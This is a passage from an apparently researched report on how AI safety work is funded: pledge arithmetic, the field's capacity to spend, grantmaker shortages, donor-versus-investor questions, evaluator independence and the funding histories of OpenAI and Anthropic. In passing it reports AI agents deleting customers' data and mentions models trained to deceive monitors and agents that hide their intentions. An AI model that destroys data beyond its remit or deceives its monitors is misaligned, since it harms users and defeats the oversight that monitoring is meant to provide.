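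### The share going to AI safety

The co-founders haven't said how they will divide their donations between causes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the pledge in a January essay that also discussed the concentration of wealth, so a large share may go to economic causes. Pollard reports, citing the Treasury Secretary, that at least one co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children.

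Funders with similar interests give a rough guide. Coefficient Giving expects to put about half of its 2026 money into AI. The OpenAI Foundation's share would be about a quarter, if it gives $1 billion in total and AI safety receives the $250 million that the AI Safety Funder Bulletin expects. Suppose the co-founders give 30 per cent of their donations to AI safety. This is an assumption, chosen because it lies between those two. At Ransohoff's payout rate, the pledge would then yield

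$112 billion × 0.30 × 0.10 ≈ $3.4 billion a year

and at the rate that Allardice cites,

$112 billion × 0.30 × 0.012 ≈ $0.4 billion a year

Strictly, Allardice's rate should apply to all of the co-founders' shares, not just the 80 per cent they pledged, which would raise the second figure to $0.5 billion. The table shows how the result changes with both assumptions.

| Paid out each year | 10% to AI safety | 30% to AI safety | 50% to AI safety |
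|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 5% | $0.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 10% | $1.1 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion |

The Bulletin's 2026 estimates for the six funders described earlier total about $1.7 billion. At the higher payout rate, the co-founders alone would give twice that. At the lower rate, they would add about as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, which would be welcome but hardly overwhelm the field.

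The share price matters nearly as much as the donors' choices. With 30 per cent going to AI safety and a 10 per cent payout, giving would be $3.0 billion a year at the late November low and $4.9 billion at the 3 December close. The $1.9 billion difference is larger than the Bulletin's total for all six funders in 2026.

### What the field can spend well

A field's *absorptive capacity* is the amount of money it can spend in a year without falling below its funders' standard. Allardice warns that being able to absorb money is different from using it well, and that the gap often widens as spending grows. GiveDirectly grew from about $40 million a year to about $250 million in 2020. It reached hundreds of thousands of families during the pandemic, but many staff burned out, and Allardice says the charity took operational risks that he would not take again. GiveDirectly only had to hand out more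 cash, while a research group that grew sixfold would need six times as many good researchers and people to supervise them.

Chuzeville's model, published in July 2026, estimates the gap between the money available for AI safety and the amount the field could use responsibly. It counts only new money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In the base case, available money rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, because the model assumes that both sources can start selling shares in 2028. The field can use only $0.92 billion that year, about four times its 2025 funding, which Chuzeville puts at $0.22 billion. Capacity catches up in 2033, by which time about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast.

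Chuzeville's model assumes a higher rate of giving. In it, the founders give about $3.7 billion a year to AI safety from a pool of $78 billion, or 4.7 per cent. The calculation above assumes a 10 per cent payout with 30 per cent of that going to AI safety, or 3 per cent overall. At Chuzeville's rate, the $112 billion pledge would yield about $5.3 billion a year for AI safety.

The estimate of what the field can use looks too low. In May, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI grants in 2026, plus more from other donors. A single foundation would then be giving more in 2026 than the model's estimate of what the whole field can use in 2028.

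Part of the difference probably comes from definitions. Chuzeville counts "strict" AI safety, and the model's figure for the whole field in 2025 is lower than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving says it gave. Timing also matters because grants often cover several years. If the average grant lasts two years, $1 billion of new grants pays for about $500 million of work a year.

Coefficient Giving may also fall short of $1 billion for AI. According to TNW, Berger puts the organisation's total giving in 2026 at $2 billion, about half of which goes to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. Spending $1 billion on AI would use nearly all of the rest, leaving almost nothing for animal welfare, scientific research and its other causes.

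Even if Chuzeville's capacity figure were only half the true figure, there would still be a large surplus for several years. In the model, capacity grows by an average of about 49 per cent a year from 2028 to 2035. If it started twice as high and grew at that rate, the field could use all the available money in 2032 instead of 2033, and the unspent money would shrink by about two-fifths.

A low payout rate would weaken the premise much more. At 1.2 per cent, the founders would give AI safety about $0.4 billion a year. Adding $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation would bring the new money to about $0.65 billion, which is less than even Chuzeville's low estimate of what the field could use in 2028. Whether there was a surplus would then depend on how much existing funders were giving.

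### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

Money can also go unspent because too few people are deciding where to send it. Muehlhauser argued this in a May post recruiting grantmakers for Coefficient Giving. He expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the organisation hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it planned in a round, and it had just extended this round's deadline because too few people had applied.

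The shortage affects new organisations most. Muehlhauser wants his staff to do more active grantmaking, so Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up their time. Some founders who would have applied may therefore find it harder to get money, even though the funder has more to give.

Julian Hazell, another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, says the organisation's technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If a shortage of good projects had been the limit, the extra staff should have found fewer of them or settled for worse ones. This is the best evidence for a grantmaker shortage, but the team was judging its own grants, and many are too recent to have produced results. Hazell also guesses that only 30 to 60 people in the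 world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If they are responsible for $1.7 billion in 2026, each has to place an average of roughly $30 million to $60 million.

The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced, and replied to Muehlhauser by naming five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models; the training programme MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He offered the list as a quick illustration, but if he is right, organisations that every grantmaker in the field already knew could have usefully spent another $50 million.

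Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has sometimes evaluated proposals. The fund brings in people with some experience of the field for a month or two, and they allocate millions of dollars using fairly simple judgements about which organisations are good and short of money. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or it does harm and the fund should stop.

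Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving rates highly might still have an unfilled budget:

- It wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving requires from its next dollar.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and staff can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
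- It is waiting for a renewal or an expansion, and nobody has time to look at it soon.

He added that some organisations might already have had a large grant approved without people hearing about it. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

These reasons point to different shortages. More grantmakers would help an organisation that is stuck in the queue or whose needs have changed since its last grant. They wouldn't help an organisation that wants independent money, because it needs another donor. They also wouldn't help one that falls below the standard, unless the standard changed. Muehlhauser didn't say how common each case was, so his reply doesn't show how much of the $50 million was held up by a lack of staff.

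If money would otherwise sit in an account, the appeal to a standard also needs explaining, especially as Coefficient Giving thinks money for AI safety is worth more now than in two years. But it can also give the money to other causes. In July it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's charities to $1 billion, which TNW reports it regards as a one-off surge.

Muehlhauser also had a partial answer about the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving was already happy to fund many of its grantees generously, and for some others he knew of specific reasons for doubt that a short investigation might miss. More importantly, he expected the new staff to spend most of their time on planning and active grantmaking, whereas the fund, as far as he knew, responded almost entirely to applications.

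This answers Alexander's dilemma but narrows the original claim. Temporary evaluators can probably handle extra money for well-known organisations, and some ways of funding need even less of their time. The shortage is most serious in active grantmaking, which the case for direct funding depends on.

Coefficient Giving may be able to relieve some of the shortage itself. Alexander had heard from Hazell that grantmakers needed perhaps six years of experience. Muehlhauser disagreed and named four people his team had hired during or soon after their studies, all of whom had directed large sums within 18 months. He said the difficulty was that a team can take on only so many beginners before it needs more managers. A commenter replied that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford, which raises the question of how widely the organisation recruits.

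### Who is short of money, and when

The AI safety field can have enough money for the next decade while a founder still lacks the money to make payroll in March. A donor deciding whether to fund someone has to know whether the evidence shows that the field has enough money or that the founder does.

The field as a whole will probably have plenty of money if the new donors give much more than the very rich usually do and AI companies keep most of their value. Neither is certain, but the sums are so large that the donors needn't match Ransohoff's 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, with the same 30 per cent going to AI safety, the co-founders' pledge would still yield $1.7 billion a year, enough to double the field's 2026 funding.

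Much less of that money will be available in 2027, when Chuzeville's model has the new sources providing only $0.41 billion. Anthropic's flotation may bring some of the 2028 money forward, but most employees can't sell until spring, and new donors will need time to decide what to support. Money given before then could be especially useful if it starts organisations that take two years to become good at their work, because they would add to the field's capacity just as the larger sums arrived.

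Some kinds of project may stay short of money. Charitable foundations face legal limits on paying for lobbying and can't pay for election campaigns, and Anthropic's new fund excludes both. Organisations that judge AI companies may have to refuse money from those companies' shares because it would create a conflict of interest. A large rise in Anthropic's share price might not give these organisations any more money they can use.

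The engineer with the plan for an auditing group could have this problem. Her first-year budget of $1 million is about 0.03 per cent of the $3.4 billion that the co-founders might give each year. But she intends to audit Anthropic and OpenAI, so she may decide she can't accept money from either company's founders, employees or foundation. Coefficient Giving might like her plan but have nobody free to investigate it until the summer. If she can't leave her job without funding, a donor who offers her $1 million in January would fund about six months of audits that otherwise wouldn't happen. The same $1 million might achieve very little at an established group that is about to receive a large renewal, because the larger funder could cut its grant by the same amount.

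## Deciding whether a project belongs with donors or the market

A funder with $1 million to spare may meet a founder whose project would do just as well with investors' money. Five questions, asked in this order, will sort most cases:

1. Who benefits from the work?
2. Can any of them pay for it?
3. Would the things they pay for also reduce catastrophic risk?
4. Would investors fund it anyway, and how much later?
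5. Would the work lose its value if the customer were also the party under judgement?

The order saves effort. If nobody can pay for a project, the later questions don't arise, and donors must either fund it or do without it. Four projects show how the questions work:

- a supplier of runtime monitoring software, which watches a business's AI agents as they work and blocks dangerous actions
- the engineer's auditing group, which would test the most advanced ("frontier") models independently of their developers
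- an institute that would advise the government of a country where no other AI safety group works
- a team doing basic alignment research, the theory of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend

### Who benefits, and who can pay

Carol N and Austin Chen tell founders to look for a beneficiary who can pay, and to fall back on donations only if there isn't one. They see AI developers, businesses that use AI, governments, and other safety organisations as possible customers. They think nonprofits are the clearer choice for research meant for publication, for public advocacy, and for work on behalf of animals or digital minds, which have no money.

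Customers' willingness to pay for safety depends partly on the law. *Why AI safety should be for-profit* argues that companies buy safety once going without it becomes expensive. For example, xAI restricted its chatbot Grok's image generation after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised pictures of real people. Costly data breaches similarly created demand for security software, and Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* puts the cybersecurity industry at $300 billion.

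The comparison is weaker for catastrophes. Businesses suffer breaches often enough to know roughly what they cost, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to work out a price. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no extra reason to prevent a disaster ten times larger than one that would bankrupt it.

Whether a project suits the market also depends on when the problem it addresses will arise. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup* (2025), Lukas Petersson starts from the idea that people pay to have problems solved, but concedes that most AI safety problems lie in the future. A founder who wants to prevent a future problem has to find customers who have a similar one today.

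### Whether customers reward the right work

The strongest argument for the market is that customers quickly show a founder when she is wrong. BlueDot calls revenue "a reality check". Carol N and Chen estimate that a donor-funded organisation waits 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds to learn what its funders think, whereas a company may learn from its sales within days.

*Why AI safety should be for-profit* quotes Kat Woods, who replies that customers buy whatever improves their own lives now, and that few care whether the purchase makes the world safer. Pleasing funders distorts a nonprofit's work a little, but Woods thinks pleasing customers distorts a company's work massively. A company may therefore improve very quickly at something that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

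BlueDot's reply is similar to Habryka's point that mistaken funders can keep a useless organisation going. Donor-funded researchers can also "work for years on the wrong problem", perhaps without anyone noticing that they have failed, whereas others can learn from a company's bankruptcy.

A rough way to weigh these arguments is to multiply how fast an organisation improves its work by the share of each improvement that reduces catastrophic risk. Suppose a charity makes one substantial improvement a year, 60 per cent of which counts, while a company makes five. The company does more good if the share of its improvements that counts is above

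0.60 ÷ 5 = 12 per cent

A company can miss that bar completely, even though it looks low. Software that gets better at stopping a chatbot from quoting the wrong price may be useless against an agent that hides its intentions. The share can even be negative if the company helps developers make models more capable. The charity's 60 per cent is just as uncertain, because an organisation without users may never find out that its true figure is zero. A funder can at least estimate the company's share by listing the features that paying customers request and counting how many would also help in the dangerous case.

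In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research argues that the share is likely to be high when what the company learns carries over both from today's AI systems to much more capable ones and from problems that many customers have to rarer ones that could be catastrophic. For example, a business buys access controls to keep out malicious people, and the same controls would limit what a misaligned AI system could reach. Hobbhahn says that anyone who thinks safety mainly needs new theory should reject the case for safety products, and that such a company is an actively bad idea if the incentives don't match.

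The match can also fail after a company has started. Like Habryka, Hobbhahn worries that AI developers will pay a safety-testing company more for tasks to train their models on, or for capability tests, than for safety tests. The company can find a plausible excuse for each step towards the more profitable work, such as that it will allow a bigger safety budget later, and Hobbhahn worries that he might make such excuses himself.

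BlueDot regards some of this drift as healthy, because the original mission may have been a mistake. But a product that sells poorly might still have reduced the risk, so a founder may abandon a sound idea for lack of buyers. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post suggests that founders build whatever sells first, then make the safer product a year later with more money and a larger team. By then, though, they will have investors and staff who joined for the first product and may not want to change.

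A nonprofit can get some of the same feedback by charging for its work. Manifund mostly supports itself with a 5 per cent fee on donations made through its platform, so it earns less if donors stop finding it useful. So the feedback argument is a good reason to look for paying users, but it isn't in itself a reason to sell shares.

### Scale, staff, distribution and donors' tastes

Selling shares can pay for rapid growth. BlueDot points to a startup, Flapping Airplanes, that raised $180 million in one round. Hobbhahn expects such funding to matter more as AI systems take over parts of safety research. He thinks an organisation might be able to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027.

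Donors can now pay for much of that range, as Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI suggests. The argument from scale is strongest for projects that need hundreds of millions of dollars or need money within weeks, and it is weak for a policy institute that would work best with eight people.

Offering shares to staff helps a company recruit, but it also gives them a financial reason to favor growth if growth and safety conflict, a drawback BlueDot doesn't discuss. A nonprofit with generous donors can compete on salary without creating that incentive, although it can't match the rewards of a very successful company.

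BlueDot's argument about distribution is harder to answer. An executive who would never read a research paper on AI risk may still buy a safety product, because executives routinely weigh costs against risks. Once such products exist, governments can require companies to use them. A nonprofit can give software away, but it may lack the sales staff and support engineers that a large bank expects.

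BlueDot also lists companies that used their position to make people safer, including Volvo, which gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt, and WhatsApp, which brought encryption to billions of users. These examples show what an established company can choose to do. They are weaker evidence that the market rewards such choices, since BlueDot says Volvo gave up market share. A young safety company would have to succeed at something else before it could make choices like these.

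The last advantage is that founders don't depend on a few donors. BlueDot argues that if one investor loses interest, a company with a good business case can go to many others. This protects a founder whose profitable project is unpopular with grantmakers, but not one whose project is unprofitable, because investors all want a return.

### Whether investors would come anyway

A donor can waste money by backing a project that investors would have financed. The economist Sabrina Howell warns of this in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research on government support for new companies. She writes that a programme that picks only the best projects may pick the ones that would have gone ahead with private money.

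The donor therefore has to estimate how long the market would take. Hobbhahn distinguishes products that people would buy if somebody made them from products that somebody is bound to make. He thinks safety products are closer to the first group, and that founders could create a market now that would otherwise take years to appear. BlueDot gives the example of Stripe, which made online payments easy for programmers in 2010, although people had been paying online since the 1990s. BlueDot argues that launching a safety product even six months sooner could matter a great deal.

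Stripe's history shows that a profitable gap in a market can stay open for more than a decade, but investors are searching for opportunities in AI much more intensively. BlueDot itself estimates that they invested about $190 billion in the field in 2025. A donor should expect the market to fill gaps in AI sooner, at least for products that resemble ordinary business software.

The market's version of a project may also be worse. Hobbhahn argues that founders who want only profit would lack the experience to build good safety tools, and would wait for failures to happen even though the worst ones have to be prevented. If he is right, funding a safety-minded founder does some good even when a competitor would have launched a similar product the same year. But the founder may be able to raise private money instead, and then the donation adds nothing.

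### Howell's study of energy grants

Economists have tested whether grants replace private money or attract it, mostly by studying government programmes. The best-studied is the American Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives research grants to small companies. Slides published by the National Academies summarise two early studies that disagreed. Lerner found that companies with grants grew faster than similar companies without them, but only if they had won no earlier award and were in regions with plenty of venture capital. Wallsten compared 367 winners with 90 rejected applicants and found that the grants replaced private research spending.

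Such comparisons are hard to trust because winners may have been better companies to begin with. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, addressed this problem using the Department of Energy's selection process. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would get a grant. A separate office then decided that number. On average, a competition had about ten applicants and fewer than two winners.

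The companies just above and just below the line were therefore likely to be similar, and which of them got the money was close to chance. Howell compared such companies across many competitions, while allowing for rank, to isolate the effect of the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

The first award was worth up to $150,000 and paid for about nine months of work to show that a technology could function. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, reports these effects:

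| Chance that a company later... | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| raised venture capital | 10% | 19% |
| earned revenue | 52% | 63% |

On average, the grants attracted private money, but a funder who looked only at the grant winners would have overestimated the effect. Of every 100 companies with a grant, 19 raised venture capital, and about 10 would have done so without the grant. A hundred grants cost $15 million, so each of the 9 additional venture-backed companies cost the government about $1.7 million.

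The grants seem to have helped companies by paying for a working demonstration. Oscilla Power, which makes electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 to build and test prototypes. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive said the tests had helped. Howell found little sign that the grants worked by signalling expert approval to investors. An applicant's rank didn't predict its later success, and nearly all of the 30 or so venture capitalists she interviewed said they learned nothing from the award.

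Winners of a first award could apply for a second, worth up to $1 million. According to Howell's NBER summary, this larger award had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) explains that this evidence is less reliable than the evidence on the first award. Each competition had too few applicants to use the same method, so Howell compared winners with losers. If the winners were better companies, that comparison would overstate the second award's effect, which makes it striking that she found so little.

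Much of the difference probably arose because many of the most promising companies didn't apply for the second award, the government's largest grant. Almost 40 per cent of the first-round winners didn't apply, and a disproportionate number of them had already raised venture capital. The rules also discouraged some good companies, since an applicant couldn't change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors.

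The benefits of the first award also went mainly to newcomers. The effect on patents fell by 20 per cent for each award a company had already won. Among larger companies that won repeatedly, the grants seem to have replaced private investment, as Wallsten had found for the programme more generally.

### How far the energy results carry over

Howell studied only for-profit companies, so her results aren't direct evidence about policy institutes or theoretical research. The monitoring company is the closest match among the four projects, but its setting is also different. Cohen et al. (2026) describe the department's grants as serving technologies with thin private markets and long development times. AI software, by contrast, has plenty of investors and can reach customers within months.

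Howell found that the grants made more difference when venture deals were scarce, which suggests that a similar grant to an AI company would attract less additional money during a boom. Suppose 40 of every 100 monitoring companies would raise venture capital without a grant, and giving each company $150,000 increased that to 44. Each additional venture-backed company would cost donors $3.75 million, more than twice as much as in Howell's study.

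The design also measures the effect only on applicants near the line, so it can't show what a grant does for an outstanding founder whom every funder wants, or for somebody who has to be persuaded to found anything. It measures success by venture capital, revenue and patents, but a safety funder can't count venture capital as a success in itself, because it brings the commercial pressures that Hobbhahn worries about.

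If a project could eventually attract investors, a donor can give a new team a small early grant to pay for the demonstration that investors want to see, and then stop funding it. Howell's results for the second award don't justify cutting off nonprofits in the same way. The best energy companies stopped applying because they could get money elsewhere, but a good research group with no prospect of revenue still needs its grant renewed.

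In later research on the Air Force's version of the programme, Howell and three colleagues compared competitions on narrowly specified topics with open ones, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital and made the military more likely to adopt its technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on either. If the same holds for AI safety, funders should treat Muehlhauser's list of missing projects as suggestions and let founders propose something better.

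### When the customer is under judgement

A business that buys monitoring software wants it to work. An AI developer that pays for an evaluation of its own model might want to find faults, but it also wants a result it can publish. This gives an evaluator who hopes to be hired again a reason to be lenient, and even an honest evaluator may struggle to convince a regulator who knows the developer paid.

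Two leading evaluators have taken opposite positions on payment from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on other donors and a small contract from the European AI Office. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in older industries, and relies on explicit conflict-of-interest rules to protect their judgement.

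Refusing payment from AI developers no longer keeps METR small. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. But refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies whose models it studies. It also needs their permission to test models before release, which donors can't buy even if they replace the developers' fees.

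Whether donors or the market should fund an evaluation depends on who will use the result. If a developer wants help finding faults to fix before release, it can pay for the evaluation with little harm. If the evaluation is supposed to persuade governments or the public that a model is safe, its value depends on trust, and money from the developer weakens that trust.

Another customer could sometimes pay for an evaluation. A bank choosing between models wants an accurate report, and an insurer that covers AI failures loses money if the evaluator is too lenient. But both would pay mainly for information about losses they expect to bear, so neither is likely to pay for a thorough search for catastrophic abilities.

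### The four projects

The table gives the answers for each project. The entries about investors are judgements.

| Project | Who could pay? | Would they pay for the right work? | Would investors fund it anyway? | Is the customer under judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Businesses | Partly | Probably, perhaps after a delay | No |
| Frontier model evaluation | AI developers, governments, insurers | Partly | They would fund private tests, but not public verdicts | Yes, if the developer pays |
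| Policy advice | The government, or companies with an interest | Seldom | No | Sometimes |
| Basic alignment research | AI developers | Seldom | Rarely | No |

#### Monitoring software

The monitoring company belongs with the market. Businesses already have the problem, since AI agents have deleted customers' data. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious case where commercial demand and safety overlap, though he adds that nobody has yet confirmed this in practice.

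A commenter under *The case for AGI safety products* raised a more basic objection. Unreliability may be keeping businesses from using AI agents, and good monitors would remove that obstacle, making AI more profitable and bringing more money to the companies developing it. Hobbhahn replied that monitors probably would make AI products more useful, but that this would do little to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people already work on full time. As the commenter pointed out, this addresses the technical concern better than the financial one, since a whole industry of monitoring companies might increase investment in AI even if one small company hardly would.

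Donors could still pay for the parts of the work that customers won't. The company might test its monitors against models trained to deceive them, or publish real examples of agents misbehaving, which researchers badly need. The commenter noted that such examples may contain customers' private code, so somebody would have to pay to remove it.

#### Independent evaluation

The engineer's group should split its work. Donors should pay for the tests whose results she intends to publish, because the results are valuable only if outsiders believe them. Investors could finance automated testing software, which developers could buy and run themselves. Hobbhahn mentions Inspect and Docent, two good testing tools that nonprofits built, and thinks companies could have built them too.

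An organisation that sells testing software to AI developers and also publicly audits them will be judging its own customers. Separate organisations would avoid this, but they would need two capable leaders in a field that is short of them. A founder who can run only one should consider what would be lost without her. Someone else will probably sell testing software, but the public audits may not happen.

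#### Policy advice in a neglected country

The institute belongs with donors. A government might pay for advice on a problem it already recognises, but the institute's purpose is to raise a problem the government has overlooked. AI companies would pay to influence the rules, but their money would put pressure on the institute to favour rules that suit them. Hobbhahn thinks governance work is generally too hard to turn into a product, although he allows that some consultancies could support themselves.

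The complaint that nobody uses some nonprofits' work applies strongly here, because an institute can publish reports for years without changing a decision. Its funder should find out whether officials ask for its help and what they do with it. A government contract, like METR's with the European AI Office, would be useful evidence even if it covered only a fraction of the institute's costs.

#### Basic alignment research

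Basic research also belongs with donors. AI developers would benefit from a theoretical advance and could afford to pay for it, but published research is a public good, so each can use it without paying. A developer that does pay has a reason to keep the result private.

Howell and other colleagues found evidence of this among American university researchers who lost federal funding and often turned to private funders. The loss roughly doubled a researcher's chance of being named as an inventor on a patent and nearly halved the chance of founding a high-technology company. The researchers also published less, especially basic work. Private funders had contracts that gave them more control over the results, and they often commercialised discoveries that would otherwise have appeared in journals.

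BlueDot accepts that companies keep secrets but argues that secret research is better than none, as long as companies bring new people into the field rather than just hiring from nonprofits. Companies doing theoretical alignment work seem unlikely to meet that condition, because few people can do such work. Hobbhahn agrees that organisations devoted to theory shouldn't be companies, because looking for customers would push them into other work.

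Whether a project belongs with donors or the market can change as its field matures. Hobbhahn compares AI safety with solar power, which depended first on scientific discoveries and later on large-scale manufacturing. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, may be making a similar shift, and the company Goodfire already sells tools for it. A donor who has funded a research team for three years should ask the five questions again before renewing the grant.

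## What became of organisations that took each kind of money

Six well-known organisations have between them tried most of the ways of paying for AI safety work.

| Organisation | First money | Later money | Legal form in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Donations, from 2015 | Investors, from 2019 | PBC under a nonprofit foundation |
| Anthropic | Safety-minded investors, from 2021 | Technology companies, venture firms, then the stock market | Listed PBC |
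| Elicit | Donations to its parent charity | Investors, from 2023 | PBC |
| Apollo Research | Donations, from 2023 | Investors and donors, from 2026 | PBC |
| Goodfire | Investors, from 2024 | Larger rounds from investors | PBC |
| METR | Donations | Donations | Nonprofit |

These cases can't show how often organisations succeed with each kind of money. There are only six, and people cite them because they survived. A company that folds after a year, or a research group whose grant lapses, usually leaves little record.

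Coordinal Research built tools for safety researchers. In May 2026 its founder published an account of what went wrong, which the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes. Coefficient Giving declined a request for $1 million, the founder used up personal savings between six-month grants, and the large AI developers released similar features. Investors might have given Coordinal more time, but it would still have faced competition from those features.

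Nobody knows how the six organisations would have fared with the other kind of money, either. Howell could compare similar energy companies, but we can't compare OpenAI with a version of itself that remained a charity. Their histories can still show what each funder got for its money and what changed afterwards.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its backers, who included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, announced pledges of $1 billion, but only about $130 million was ever donated. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a three-year grant of $30 million, a little under a quarter of the $130 million.

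In return for the grant, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it made the grant more for the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance through this partnership than for the research the money would fund. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI.

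By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing. It set up a company under the nonprofit's control, limited the profits investors could take, and raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner soon left the board. The directors had legal control, but the company couldn't survive without its staff and Microsoft's computers.

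In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss regards this as a general weakness of companies designed to put the public first. Whoever supplies the capital, computing power or expertise has leverage over the directors. Even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to restructure. The reported version would have ended the nonprofit's control, and in April 2025 an open letter whose signatories included three Nobel laureates urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it. That same month SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, with part of the money conditional on such a restructuring, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general had won concessions in return for allowing the change. A nonprofit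 foundation still governs the company, and a committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

OpenAI's donors got no shares, but the charity they funded kept about a quarter of the company. If the OpenAI Foundation gives AI safety the $250 million that the AI Safety Funder Bulletin expects for 2026, that one year of giving will be about eight times what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. But Open Philanthropy doesn't choose where that money goes, and it no longer has the board seat that justified its grant.

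OpenAI's move to investors is weak evidence about how a small grant affects a small organisation. Training the largest models costs more than any donor can pay, so plentiful donations would probably not have kept OpenAI a charity. SoftBank's commitment alone is more than 20 times the Bulletin's 2026 estimate for all six main safety funders combined. An auditing group with five staff, by contrast, may never need investors.

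### Anthropic

The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company that sold shares from the start. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million that May. Dustin Moskovitz and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, led a second round of $580 million.

These investors got shares but little formal control. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn attends board meetings as an observer, so he has no vote. Safety-minded shareholders also lose their influence when their shares are sold, as happened to FTX after it went bankrupt. Its administrators sold its shares in 2024, mostly to ordinary financial investors, for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

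Ordinary capital soon far exceeded Anthropic's early rounds. In September 2023 Amazon promised up to $4 billion, more than 30 times the entire first round. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that by February 2026 Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $380 billion, and that within two weeks it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Nine months later it listed on the Nasdaq.

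Anthropic hopes to protect its mission through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with extensive powers over the company and trustees who have no financial stake in it. Weiss is sceptical of this too. The trustees may have fewer conflicts of interest than the founders, but they know less about the technology and may overlook a danger that an insider would see.

### Did safety-minded money help or speed up the race?

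On the favourable reading, early money from people worried about AI bought influence over a leading developer and produced a fortune for charity. There is some evidence for the influence. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and that Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. According to Transformer, Anthropic has also given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs political candidates who support AI safety regulation.

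The low estimate of what the co-founders' pledge would bring AI safety is $0.4 billion a year, more than three times what Anthropic raised in its first round.

The unfavourable reading is that the same money helped create two of the strongest competitors in a race to build dangerous technology. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI, and Anthropic became a capable rival to OpenAI. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up its own model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting concern that top companies are close to having AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

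Both readings assume that the early money mattered. If ordinary investors would have financed Anthropic a year later on similar terms, Tallinn and the others would deserve credit for about a year of its safety research and blame for about a year of extra competition. If nobody else would have financed it, they could claim credit for the whole pledge but would also be responsible for everything Anthropic added to the race. A defender of the investment can't credit it with all the donations and also say that the race would have happened anyway.

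If another company would have taken Anthropic's place, the early investors changed who ran the third or fourth leading laboratory without much changing how fast the field moved. Amazon's eagerness to invest in 2023 shows how much money was available for such a company. But by then Anthropic was more than two years old and had working models, so we can't infer from its later popularity whether an ordinary investor would have backed it in 2021.

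The timing of the donations also weakens the favourable reading, because they are largest when Anthropic is most successful. That is also when spare money is most plentiful, so each extra dollar achieves least. If the investment shortened the time left to prepare for more powerful systems, later donations may not make up for the lost time.

Tallinn became more doubtful about relying on a company's good intentions. After Altman's dismissal and return, he told the news site Semafor that the world should not count on such voluntary governance working as intended. Safety funders who bought shares in either company to gain influence would have needed that governance to work when a great deal of money was at stake.

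### Elicit and Apollo Research

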